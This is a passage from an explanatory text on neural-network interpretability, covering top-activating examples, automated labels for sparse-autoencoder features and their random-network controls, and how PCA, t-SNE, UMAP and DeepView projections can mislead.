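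People find patterns easily, so even the observation that the examples share something is less reliable than it looks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn.

| Sentences in the set | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
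|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

So the patterns in the top examples are mostly real. Surprisingly, the random directions in the middle row looked just as meaningful as the network's neurons.

### Three meanings for one neuron

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that represented each sentence as 768 numbers in their setup. For neuron 221, one of those numbers, the top examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron confidently.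 Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections.

Suppose, for example, that a collection contains three clusters of sentences, about songs at (4, 1), recipes at (1, 4) and jokes at (−3, −3). The direction (1, 0) gives them activations of 4, 1 and −3, so its top examples are all about songs. The arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 3.2, 3.8 and −4.2, so its top examples are all about recipes. Any direction has some cluster furthest along it, and that cluster will be coherent because the model places similar sentences close together. A different collection has different clusters, so the same direction can get a different label.

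Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions in BERT. Their four collections occupied separate regions of the representation space, and top examples with a clear pattern tended to be close neighbours. Unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. One, a question about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. This resembles the training images with long gradients, which matched queries of every class. When the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences, the changing meanings persisted.

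They divided the sentences in each collection into fifths by how strongly they activated a BERT neuron, then counted how often individual words appeared in each fifth. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the fifths for 1.7% of word-neuron pairs. It did so for 23% to 30% of pairs, depending on the collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. Some directions in BERT therefore track the same thing across collections, but looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to identify them.

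### Adding weaker responses and inactive cases

Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 sentences, all of them questions that quote a title. The 100 strongest responses are to questions about songs, and the other 900 are to questions about films and books. The top ten examples suggest the label "questions about songs".

To test this label, someone draws 50 sentences evenly from the 1,000 and adds 50 to which the unit does not respond. About five of the first 50 are about songs. A person who relies on the label would accept those five, wrongly reject the other 45, and correctly reject all 50 of the added sentences. The score is 55 out of 100, barely better than guessing, although the label fitted the top ten perfectly. Someone who had also seen sentences that activate the unit more weakly would probably have chosen a better label.

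Inactive sentences help reveal the opposite mistake, a label that is too broad. The label "questions" fits all 50 active sentences, but if half of the 50 inactive ones are also questions, it wrongly fits those 25 and scores 75 out of 100. The score depends on which inactive sentences the test includes. In a collection with few other questions, randomly chosen inactive sentences would rarely show that the label is too broad.

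Several recent studies include such cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. It then tests the label on random inactive text and on harder cases, where a feature with a similar direction is active but the one under test is not. Like criticisms added to a set of prototypes, these additions show what a one-sided selection leaves out. They also help with image models. Borowski and colleagues found that adding the least activating images improved people's predictions, and three participants said these images had played an important part in their decisions.

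When two properties occur together, such as a bird's colour and its species, even a well-sampled list may not show which one the feature responds to. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore constructed pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. If changing only that attribute changes the feature's activation as expected, the label has passed a much stricter test than matching what the top examples have in common. Autoencoders with more features sometimes did worse on this test, and moderate sizes gave the best results.

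### Good labels for networks that have learnt nothing

Automated scores summarise how well the labels fit. Korznikov and colleagues took 200 features at random and had a language model label each one from up to 15 top examples. A separate copy of the model then used the labels to sort 100 new passages into active and inactive ones. For a standard autoencoder, it sorted 90% correctly. Such a score is evidence that a feature detects what its label describes. Readers may also infer that the autoencoder has found something the model learnt.

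Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained sparse autoencoders on versions of these models with random parameters, including the models as they were before training. In a further control, they replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

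A language model wrote the labels, then judged whether the words marked in new passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest model, where random versions scored relatively low. An earlier study of a single-layer network also found a clear difference. The overlap is therefore common, especially in larger models, but not universal.

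Heap and colleagues' examples suggest why random networks do so well. In one untrained model, a feature responded to the word "papers", whether it meant abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. A random network can produce such a feature because it receives the same vector for "papers" each time and transforms it consistently. The feature's label mentions the word and is basically correct. Other labels are worse. A feature in another random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company's name and in "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority.

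One trained feature was labeled as being about economics and business, and its three top examples all contained "Development", as in "Economic Development Authority". Those examples cannot show whether the feature responds to the subject or only to the word. Testing it on passages about economic growth that don't contain the word, and on passages about child development, would help show which.

To measure the difference across many features, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens:

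H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token t. If all the activation falls on "papers", H is 0, and if it spreads evenly over eight tokens, H is 3. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, and some features combined a high H with an accurate label. In the random models, H stayed lower, and features that responded to many words tended to have poor labels. The average label scores did not reflect this effect of training.

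The control shows that a high average score doesn't establish that a network learnt the labelled features. The labels can still be accurate, since the "papers" feature does respond to "papers". Heap and colleagues also explicitly reject the conclusion that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result clearly separates detection from use, because an untrained language model can contain a unit that reliably detects a word even though the model's output is useless.

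### Changing the unit

To find out whether a model uses a property, an experimenter has to change the unit's activation and check whether the output changes. In the earlier toy model, a hidden neuron that copied the ignored feature would have perfectly consistent top examples, but setting its activation to zero would never change the output.

A change in the output isn't enough to confirm the label, though. If setting a supposed song unit to zero makes the model worse at everything, the model relies on the unit, but probably not because it represents songs. It would be better evidence if setting the unit to zero changed what the model writes about songs and little else.

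RAVEL, a test that Korznikov and colleagues used, measures this kind of selective effect. While the model processes a statement about Paris, the experimenters replace some feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the edit changes the chosen fact and how often it preserves the others.

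Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to a random starting point. Unlike Heap and colleagues, they used a trained language model. The restricted autoencoder scored nearly the same as the ordinary one on both measures, with 0.88 against 0.90 for its labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The restricted directions were only partly "close to random", because training could move them until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along its random start and 0.6 at right angles to it, so training could determine 36% of its squared length. Stricter versions did worse. Editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the directions could not move at all, and to 0.63 when the experimenters fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each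 feature. In that last version, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. Training the autoencoder therefore helps, but a partly random one can reach nearly the same scores as a fully trained one.

RAVEL also learns which of tens of thousands of features to swap. A successful edit shows that the chosen set carries information about the country, but it doesn't show that any single feature in the set fits its label. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

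Researchers also disagree about what interventions on directions can show. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these methods may create interpretability illusions of their own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that their definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

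Interventions can also be part of the explanation shown to people or language models. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether adding other images to the top examples makes a feature's activations easier to predict. A language model predicts which of two images activates the feature more. In some conditions it receives only the top examples, and in others it also receives the least activating images, or reconstructions of the top examples with the feature amplified and suppressed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* relates label scores to how much the model depends on a feature, by comparing scores for the 100 features whose removal damages the model most with scores for 100 random features.

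## How a projection of a model's representation is made

A projection can show ten thousand cases at once, far more than a person could study one by one as neighbours or top-activating sentences. It reduces the vector that one layer of the model computes for each case to two coordinates and plots the case as a dot. Cases with similar vectors should end up close together, but no method achieves this for every case, and methods differ in what information they lose.

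### Inputs, layer, distance and colour

To make a projection, a researcher first chooses the inputs, such as a random sample of test images, and then the layer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps several layers of GoogLeNet, the image classifier used in the experiments on top-activating photographs. In the map of an early layer, fabrics with similar textures are close together, while the maps of later layers show specific types of clothing.

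A projection can also be made directly from the input data, without a model. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) mapped 6,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits from their pixel values. The ten digits formed almost perfectly separate clusters, which reflects the images rather than a model's representation of them.

The third choice is how to measure distance, usually with straight-line distance or a measure based on the cosine. This choice raises the same difficulties as it does in a search for neighbours.

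The last step is to colour the dots. In van der Maaten and Hinton's maps, the labels determined only the colours, not the positions. Colouring by the network's predictions instead would leave every dot in place but could hide the network's errors. The misread 6 stands out among the zeros when dots are coloured by true label, but has the same colour as them when dots are coloured by prediction. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, the two versions of a 6,000-digit map would differ in the colour of only about 60 dots, so they are easy to mistake for each other.

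| Position comes from | Colour shows | What the picture is about |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | True label | Whether images of the same digit look alike |
| Pixels | Prediction | Which images the network puts in the same class |
| Last hidden layer | True label | Whether the network's representation separates the digits |
| Last hidden layer | Prediction | How the network's answers relate to its representation |

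A map that shows only the true labels doesn't show the network's predictions. The stray 6 looks like an error, but the network may have classified it correctly using dimensions that the map leaves out. One remedy is to show both the label and the prediction, as Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) do in *From Embeddings to Exploration* by dividing each dot into slices, one for each.

### Four points that do not fit on paper

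In three dimensions, four cases can all be at distance 1 from one another, at the corners of a pyramid whose faces are equilateral triangles. On a flat page, three of them fit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the fourth can't be at distance 1 from all three. The only point equally far from the three corners is the centre of the triangle, at a distance of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. A square with sides of 1 doesn't work either, because its diagonals are about 1.41.

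The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that 11 points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. A network that represented the ten digits as equally different would need nine dimensions, so a flat map would make some pairs of digits look more alike than others. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites a theoretical result that any method drawing in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

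### PCA keeps the largest spread

*Principal component analysis* (PCA), which goes back to work by Hotelling in 1933, looks at the cloud of points from the angle at which it appears most spread out:

1. Subtract the average vector x̄ from every case, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
2. Find the direction v₁, of length 1, along which the variance (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨xᵢ − x̄, v₁⟩² is greatest.
3. Find the direction v₂ with the greatest variance among those at right angles to v₁.
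4. Place each case at the coordinates ⟨x − x̄, v₁⟩ and ⟨x − x̄, v₂⟩.
5. Report the share of the total variance that these two directions keep.

Suppose a layer represents four cases with three numbers each. Their average is (10, 10, 10), and the two directions are v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Case | Representation | After centring | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (16, 18, 11) | (6, 8, 1) | (10, 0) |
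| B | (4, 2, 11) | (−6, −8, 1) | (−10, 0) |
| C | (6, 13, 9) | (−4, 3, −1) | (0, 5) |
| D | (14, 7, 9) | (4, −3, −1) | (0, −5) |

The variance is 50 along v₁, 12.5 along v₂ and 1 along the remaining direction. The map therefore keeps about 98% of the variance (62.5/63.5), and distances barely change. For example, A and C are 11.36 apart in the representation and 11.18 apart on the map.

A map that keeps a high share of the variance can still leave out what affects the model's output. This map leaves out the third number, which is 11 for A and B and 9 for C and D. If the output depended only on that number, the map would contain nothing that affects the output, even with 98% of the variance. PCA ranks directions by how much the cases vary along them, which may not match how much each direction affects the output.

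PCA is best at keeping dissimilar cases apart, because distant points contribute most to the variance. But it can put unrelated cases on top of each other if they differ only in the directions it discards. For the four equidistant points, every viewing angle keeps exactly two thirds of the variance, including one from which two of the points coincide.

*Embedding Comparator* (2019), a tool for comparing the representations of two models, uses PCA by default because PCA shows the overall structure and gives the same result on every run.

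### t-SNE keeps neighbours together

Often the viewer cares more about which cases are neighbours than about how far apart the distant ones are. *t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding* (t-SNE), the method that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, first turns distances into probabilities. If case i had to pick a neighbour at random, with close cases more likely than distant ones, it would pick case j with probability

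p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − x_k‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The constant σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. For three other points at distances 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1% if σᵢ is 1, and 49%, 33% and 18% if σᵢ is 2.

Users set σᵢ indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours that count, and the program finds the σᵢ that gives each case that perplexity. The perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities, the same measure of spread that Heap and colleagues used for tokens. In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 when σᵢ is 1 and 2.8 when σᵢ is 2. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. Cases in crowded regions get a small σᵢ and isolated cases a large one, so every case has about the same effective number of neighbours.

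For each pair, the program averages the two probabilities and divides by the number of cases, which gives a single value pᵢⱼ. It then scatters the dots at random near the centre of the map and computes a corresponding value from their positions y:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This formula falls much more slowly with distance than the Gaussian one, so statisticians say it has a *heavy tail*. It is used because a flat map has too little room for moderately distant cases. If cases fill ten dimensions evenly, doubling the radius around a case multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so for every case within distance 1, there are about 1,023 between distances 1 and 2. On a flat map, doubling the radius multiplies the area by only 4, so the moderately distant cases would crowd the middle. The heavy tail lets them move outwards. Before dividing by the sum, a similarity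 of 0.5 corresponds to a map distance of 0.83 under a Gaussian, exp(−d²), and 1 under the heavy-tailed formula. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9.

The last step moves the dots to reduce the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly the values q match the values p:

Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to springs that pull two dots together if they are too far apart and push them apart if they are too close. t-SNE gives most weight to keeping neighbours together, because the measure penalises separating them more than it penalises drawing distant points close together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which are neighbours drawn too far apart, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with the values reversed, which are distant points drawn too close together, adds −0.02. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must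 add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the true neighbours.

t-SNE worked well on the MNIST pixels. When each of 6,000 digits was given the label of its nearest dot on the t-SNE map, 5.13% of the labels were wrong, compared with 5.75% when using the nearest image in the original 784 dimensions.

### UMAP draws a graph of neighbours

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection* from topology, but they also describe it as drawing a *graph*, a network of points joined by links. UMAP starts by linking each case to its k nearest neighbours, where k is often 15. The link from case i to case j has the weight

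w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from case i to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses σᵢ so that the weights from each case add up to log₂ k. For the case with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, k is 3 and the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. They would be the same at distances 11, 12 and 13, because only the distance beyond the nearest neighbour counts. Even an isolated case therefore has a strong link to something.

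The two directions of a link can have different weights, a and b, which UMAP merges into a single weight, a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.9. UMAP then draws the graph by moving the dots repeatedly. Linked dots attract each other in proportion to the link's weight, and each time a link pulls on a dot, a few randomly chosen dots push it away. The movements shrink until the layout settles.

UMAP is built to preserve the pattern of links, which depends strongly on k. A small k shows fine detail but can break the map into many pieces, while a large k shows broad structure and averages out the detail. Another setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly dots can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues describe it as essentially aesthetic.

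They also wrote that UMAP arguably preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) explain the difference between the two more simply. When they multiplied the attraction in t-SNE by about 4, its map of MNIST looked like UMAP's. Standard t-SNE had separated the ten digits with little white space between them. With more attraction, the clusters shrank, wide gaps opened, and 4, 7 and 9 formed one group and 3, 5 and 8 another. At a factor of 30, all the clusters joined. In UMAP, attraction is stronger relative to repulsion because the method samples only a few repelling dots at a time, which greatly weakens the total repulsion.

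Across the datasets tested, strong attraction showed continuous change better, while strong repulsion showed separate clusters better and kept more of the true neighbours. Choosing between t-SNE and UMAP therefore partly means choosing which of these to favour, though few people who accept the default settings would know they had made that choice.

### Maps of words, songs and phrases

Engineers often use *embedding* to mean a representation of items such as words or songs as points in space. Smilkov, Reif et al. (*Embedding Projector*, 2016) built a web tool for exploring embeddings after informally interviewing colleagues, who wanted to inspect a point's neighbours, see clusters and overall shape, and find meaningful directions.

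A list of neighbours is enough for the first task. An engineer building a music recommender can check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go". The Embedding Projector shows such a list, with distances, when a user clicks a dot. But the list doesn't show whether rock songs form one large group or several small ones, or which songs lie between rock and folk. The engineer would have to read thousands of lists to work this out, while a map gives a first impression at once.

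The tool also lets users define their own axes, whose meaning they choose in advance, unlike the axes of a t-SNE map. A user types two searches, and the program averages the vectors matching each one and uses the difference between the averages as an axis. With a collection of short email phrases, one such view showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks.

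### Activation atlases

Carter and colleagues replaced the dots with pictures of what a layer represents. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random patch of each, which gave a million vectors of up to several hundred numbers. They used UMAP to place these vectors on a plane and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and generated an image that would produce roughly that average. They labelled each cell with the class that the average vector most supported, according to a linear estimate.

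In a middle layer, the images changed gradually from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water had separate regions in that layer, but a later layer combined them in one region that supported the class "sandbar". A list of the images that most activate one neuron shows neither these transitions nor the combinations of neurons.

The atlas also suggested a weakness in the network that could be tested. Among the cells that supported "great white shark", one icon resembled the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger ball, it became "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and compared them with patches of random noise. The ten patches changed the answer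 to the intended class about 40% of the time. A list of photographs that the network classified as sharks would probably have shown only sharks and missed this weakness. But the evidence for the weakness came from testing the patches, and the team noted that many icons don't lead to patches that work.

Each icon also shows an average that perhaps no photograph produces. In the earlier experiments with GoogLeNet, synthetic images helped people less than real photographs did.

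### Maps that colour the plane by predicted class

A scatter plot leaves the space between its dots blank. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, fill it with the classifier's predictions in four steps:

1. UMAP places a sample of images on the plane, using a distance that depends on the classifier.
2. The program lays a fine grid over the plane and constructs an image for each grid point, as a weighted average of image vectors fitted to the sample. Vectors close to the grid point count most.
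3. The classifier predicts a class for every constructed image.
4. The background takes the colour of the predicted class, and is more intense where the classifier is more certain.

The colour of each dot shows its true label, so a dot that doesn't match its background is a likely error. A cross in the colour of the predicted class marks each actual error.

The distance between images x and y adds up changes along a straight line from one to the other, through the points p₀ = x, p₁, …, pₙ = y:

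d(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ [(1 − λ) d_JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖]

Here f gives the predicted probabilities, and d_JS measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.83 if they give probability 1 to two different classes. The second part is the ordinary distance, and λ, which Schulz and colleagues set to 0.65, controls the relative weight of the two parts. Suppose the classifier gives two images probability 1 of being ships. The d_JS between those two predictions is 0. But if it gives an image halfway between them probability 1 of being a car, the line between the ships crosses from ship to car and back, which adds at least 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 to the sum of the d_JS values. The two ships can then appear in separate regions of the map.

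Schulz and colleagues tested this with a network that classified CIFAR photographs with 91.7% accuracy. The five nearest dots predicted the network's answer for only 18.3% of images when UMAP used ordinary distances, and for 96.3% when it used the new distance. Part of this improvement is expected, because the new distance is calculated partly from the network's predictions. The background is less reliable. For images not used to fit step 2, the network gave the constructed image the same class as the original 83.3% of the time, so about one in six of these positions had the wrong colour.

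In another test, Schulz and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing after adding a small pattern to some images of bags and changing their labels. The network was still 90% accurate on normal test images. On a map of 600 test images, some trousers were unexpectedly close to the bags. Images constructed from that area showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network classified as trousers. A neighbour list could have revealed this too, but only if someone had used one of the altered bags as the query. Schulz and colleagues had planted the pattern themselves, so the test doesn't show how often an auditor without that knowledge would notice such a group. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) builds on DeepView to draw similar maps for language models.

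### Maps of texts, conversations and features

Newer tools handle far larger collections. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) shows a map of 196,630 wine reviews. A user has filtered the map to wines from three countries within a chosen range of ratings and opened an outlying dot to read the review. Without the map, the user would have had no particular reason to pick that review. *WizMap* (2023) adds context at several zoom levels, so users can explore both the broad layout and small regions.

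A company could map conversations with its chatbot in the same way, by using an embedding model to turn each conversation into a vector. If the embedding model is separate from the chatbot, the map shows how the embedding model represents the conversations. A cluster about tax would show that many people asked about tax, but not how the chatbot represents the subject.

In a map of a language model's features, each dot is a feature, and its position comes from the feature's direction in a sparse autoencoder. Of the three directions in the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.8 with (0, 1) and 0.6 with (1, 0), so it should appear closer to (0, 1). Such a map can show that a supposed cooking feature has twenty similar features, which its own top examples could not show. But if the names on the dots come from top-activating examples, they have all the weaknesses of labels made that way,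 and a neat group of similar names can make them look more trustworthy than they are.

### Only the sampled cases appear

A static map shows only the inputs that someone put into it. If a model fails on one image in 1,000, a random sample of 300 images, the number in DeepView's CIFAR map, has a 74% chance of containing no such failure. A larger sample is more likely to include rare cases. Carter and colleagues generally used a million activations, though they found that 100,000 were often enough. But a larger sample of ImageNet photographs still won't show how the network represents kinds of images that ImageNet doesn't contain.

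Some tools let users explore beyond the sample. Vanbrabant and colleagues trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into images. When a user points to an empty part of the map, their system generates an image for that position and shows the classifier's prediction for it. The prediction is real, but the image may be unlike any the classifier would be given in practice. Vanbrabant and colleagues therefore recommend using the system to form hypotheses, and warn against reading it as a literal picture of the decision boundaries.

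Generated images still depend on the original sample. The backdoor in the clothing network showed up because 20 of the 600 test images contained the planted pattern. If all 600 had been normal, DeepView would have constructed its background from normal images, and the bags and trousers would probably have looked normal too.

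## What can and cannot be read off a projection

People can misread a map even when its sample is good, because some of what it shows comes from the projection method rather than the data. They commonly draw five conclusions: that two cases are neighbours, that a group of dots is a cluster, that two clusters are far apart, that the members of a cluster vary a lot, and that a case is an outlier. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP support these conclusions to different degrees.

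| Conclusion | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases are neighbours | Only if the discarded variance is small | Probably in the same region, often not the nearest cases | Same as t-SNE |
| A group is a cluster | A gap is real, but separate clusters can overlap | Clear clusters usually appear, but a wide gap may be tiny in the data | Similar in experiments |
| Two clusters are far apart | Yes, at least as far as drawn | No | No |
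| A cluster is spread out | Yes, in the two directions shown | No | No |
| A case is an outlier | A distant dot is a distant case, but some outliers stay hidden | Extreme outliers cannot appear as extreme | Outliers often land inside clusters |

PCA only discards directions, so it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Most of the PCA column follows from this. If two dots are 5 units apart on the map, the cases are at least 5 units apart in the representation. t-SNE and UMAP can stretch distances as well as shrink them.

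### Are neighbouring dots neighbouring cases?

Much of the evidence comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers describe each cell by the activity of thousands of genes and map the cells with the same methods. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. They measured the difference with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct cells in the two lists. For t-SNE and UMAP, the average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

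The data was first reduced with PCA, often to 50 dimensions, as is common practice. This step alone lost many neighbours, but the maps also disagreed with the PCA-reduced data, with average distances above 0.8.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) found in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of cells' ten nearest neighbours. With both methods, a cell's neighbours on the map still correctly indicated its type more than 90% of the time. So most of the dots around a given dot are not its nearest cases, but they tend to be cases of the same kind. If a map puts the misread 6 among the zeros, the viewer can take that general location fairly seriously. Searching the representation is a better way to find the 6's three nearest neighbours than picking the three closest dots.

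Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) shows this with graphs that link each case to its neighbours. A drawing preserves the graph if all linked dots are less than some distance r apart and all other pairs are at least r apart. Suppose one case has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. A flat page has room for only five of them, because any six dots around a centre include two separated by an angle of 60° or less, and those two are less than r apart.

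Most graphs need far more than two dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Reiterman and colleagues that, for n ≥ 37, all but a fraction 1/n of n-point graphs need at least n/15 ordinary dimensions. For 10,000 points, that is 667 dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues' own theorem allows any kind of space with distances and some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours. Even then, the number of dimensions that most graphs need grows with log n.

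However, in most graphs each case is linked to about half of the others, which is very unlike a list of 15 nearest neighbours. If every case has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension grows more slowly but never stops growing. Some graphs are easy to draw, such as rings, chains and separate groups whose members are all neighbours of each other. The general bound is also weak at ordinary sizes. For 10,000 cases without overlap, it gives only about 1.9 dimensions, which does not rule out a flat map. The theorem shows that no method can work for all data, but an analyst still has to measure how wrong a particular map is.

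Even in random graphs with clear clusters (many links inside clusters and few between them), the required dimension usually grows with the number of cases. A map can put every case in the right cluster and still show the wrong neighbours within it.

### Real clusters usually appear

t-SNE starts with a phase called *early exaggeration*. For the first 250 steps, a widely used program multiplies every value pᵢⱼ by 12, so that attraction dominates. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that, with suitable settings, each well-separated cluster in the data contracts exponentially fast to a small ball during this phase. Two clusters could contract to the same place, but from a random start this is extremely unlikely. The standard settings meet the conditions of the proof for up to roughly 20,000 points, and for larger datasets the contraction slows down.

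Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, gave conditions under which t-SNE very probably shows all the clusters. They count a cluster as fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as from any dot outside it. The data must meet three conditions:

- No cluster is much smaller than average.
- Distances within a cluster are nearly equal. A number γ sets how much they may vary.
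- The squared distance between cases from different clusters is at least 1 + γ log n times the typical squared distance within either cluster.

With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the last factor is about 1.92, so cases from different clusters must be about 1.39 times as far apart as cases from the same cluster. Round Gaussian clusters in 10,000 dimensions have a radius of about 100, and centres roughly 10 apart are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. PCA can easily miss such clusters. When Arora and colleagues generated ten Gaussian clusters with centres half a radius apart, PCA merged them into one cloud, while t-SNE showed them separately.

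These theorems guarantee that sufficiently clear clusters in the data will appear on the map, but not that every group on the map is a cluster in the data, or that t-SNE will show clusters that fail the theorems' conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yang and colleagues, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE represented badly even after reasonable tuning.

A projection can also break continuous data into pieces. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran standard t-SNE on points along a simple line in three dimensions, the random start tangled the line and the later steps couldn't untangle it. Chari and Pachter used UMAP to map a flat sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, and separate islands appeared for some settings of the number of neighbours. Two islands of animal photographs may therefore be the two ends of a gradual transition.

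### Adding 10,000 to every squared distance

A map with well-separated clusters can also come from data with almost no separation. A common measure of separation is the *silhouette score*. For a case i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of a dataset is the average over all cases. A score close to 1 means tight clusters far apart, a score near 0 means hardly any separation, and a negative score means that clusters overlap.

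Suppose four points form two pairs, with a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 100 between points from different pairs. The points then move so that every squared distance grows by 10,000. This is always possible with enough dimensions, and three dimensions are enough for four points.

| | Original | After adding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a pair | 1 | 10,001 |
| Squared distance between pairs | 100 | 10,100 |
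| Distance within a pair | 1 | 100.005 |
| Distance between pairs | 10 | 100.499 |
| Silhouette score | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Probability that a point picks its partner as neighbour, with σ = 5 | 78% | 78% |

In the second dataset all four points are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE treats the two datasets identically. For any constant C,

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) · exp(−C / 2σ²)

The last factor appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. The two datasets therefore give the same probabilities at any given σ, and the search for the chosen perplexity finds the same σ for both. After that, t-SNE uses only the probabilities, so it can produce the same pictures from either dataset.

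Bergam and colleagues proved that any dataset with a positive silhouette score has such impostors, with scores arbitrarily close to 0. They built one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. They also took 200 points at exactly equal distances and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes led to very different t-SNE maps.

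Adding the same number to every squared distance doesn't change the order of the neighbours. A clear cluster on a t-SNE map is therefore evidence that its members are closer to each other than to other cases, but the difference may be less than 1%, as it is here. The result doesn't contradict Linderman and Steinerberger, because their proof defines clusters by the values pᵢⱼ, which are the same for a dataset and its impostor.

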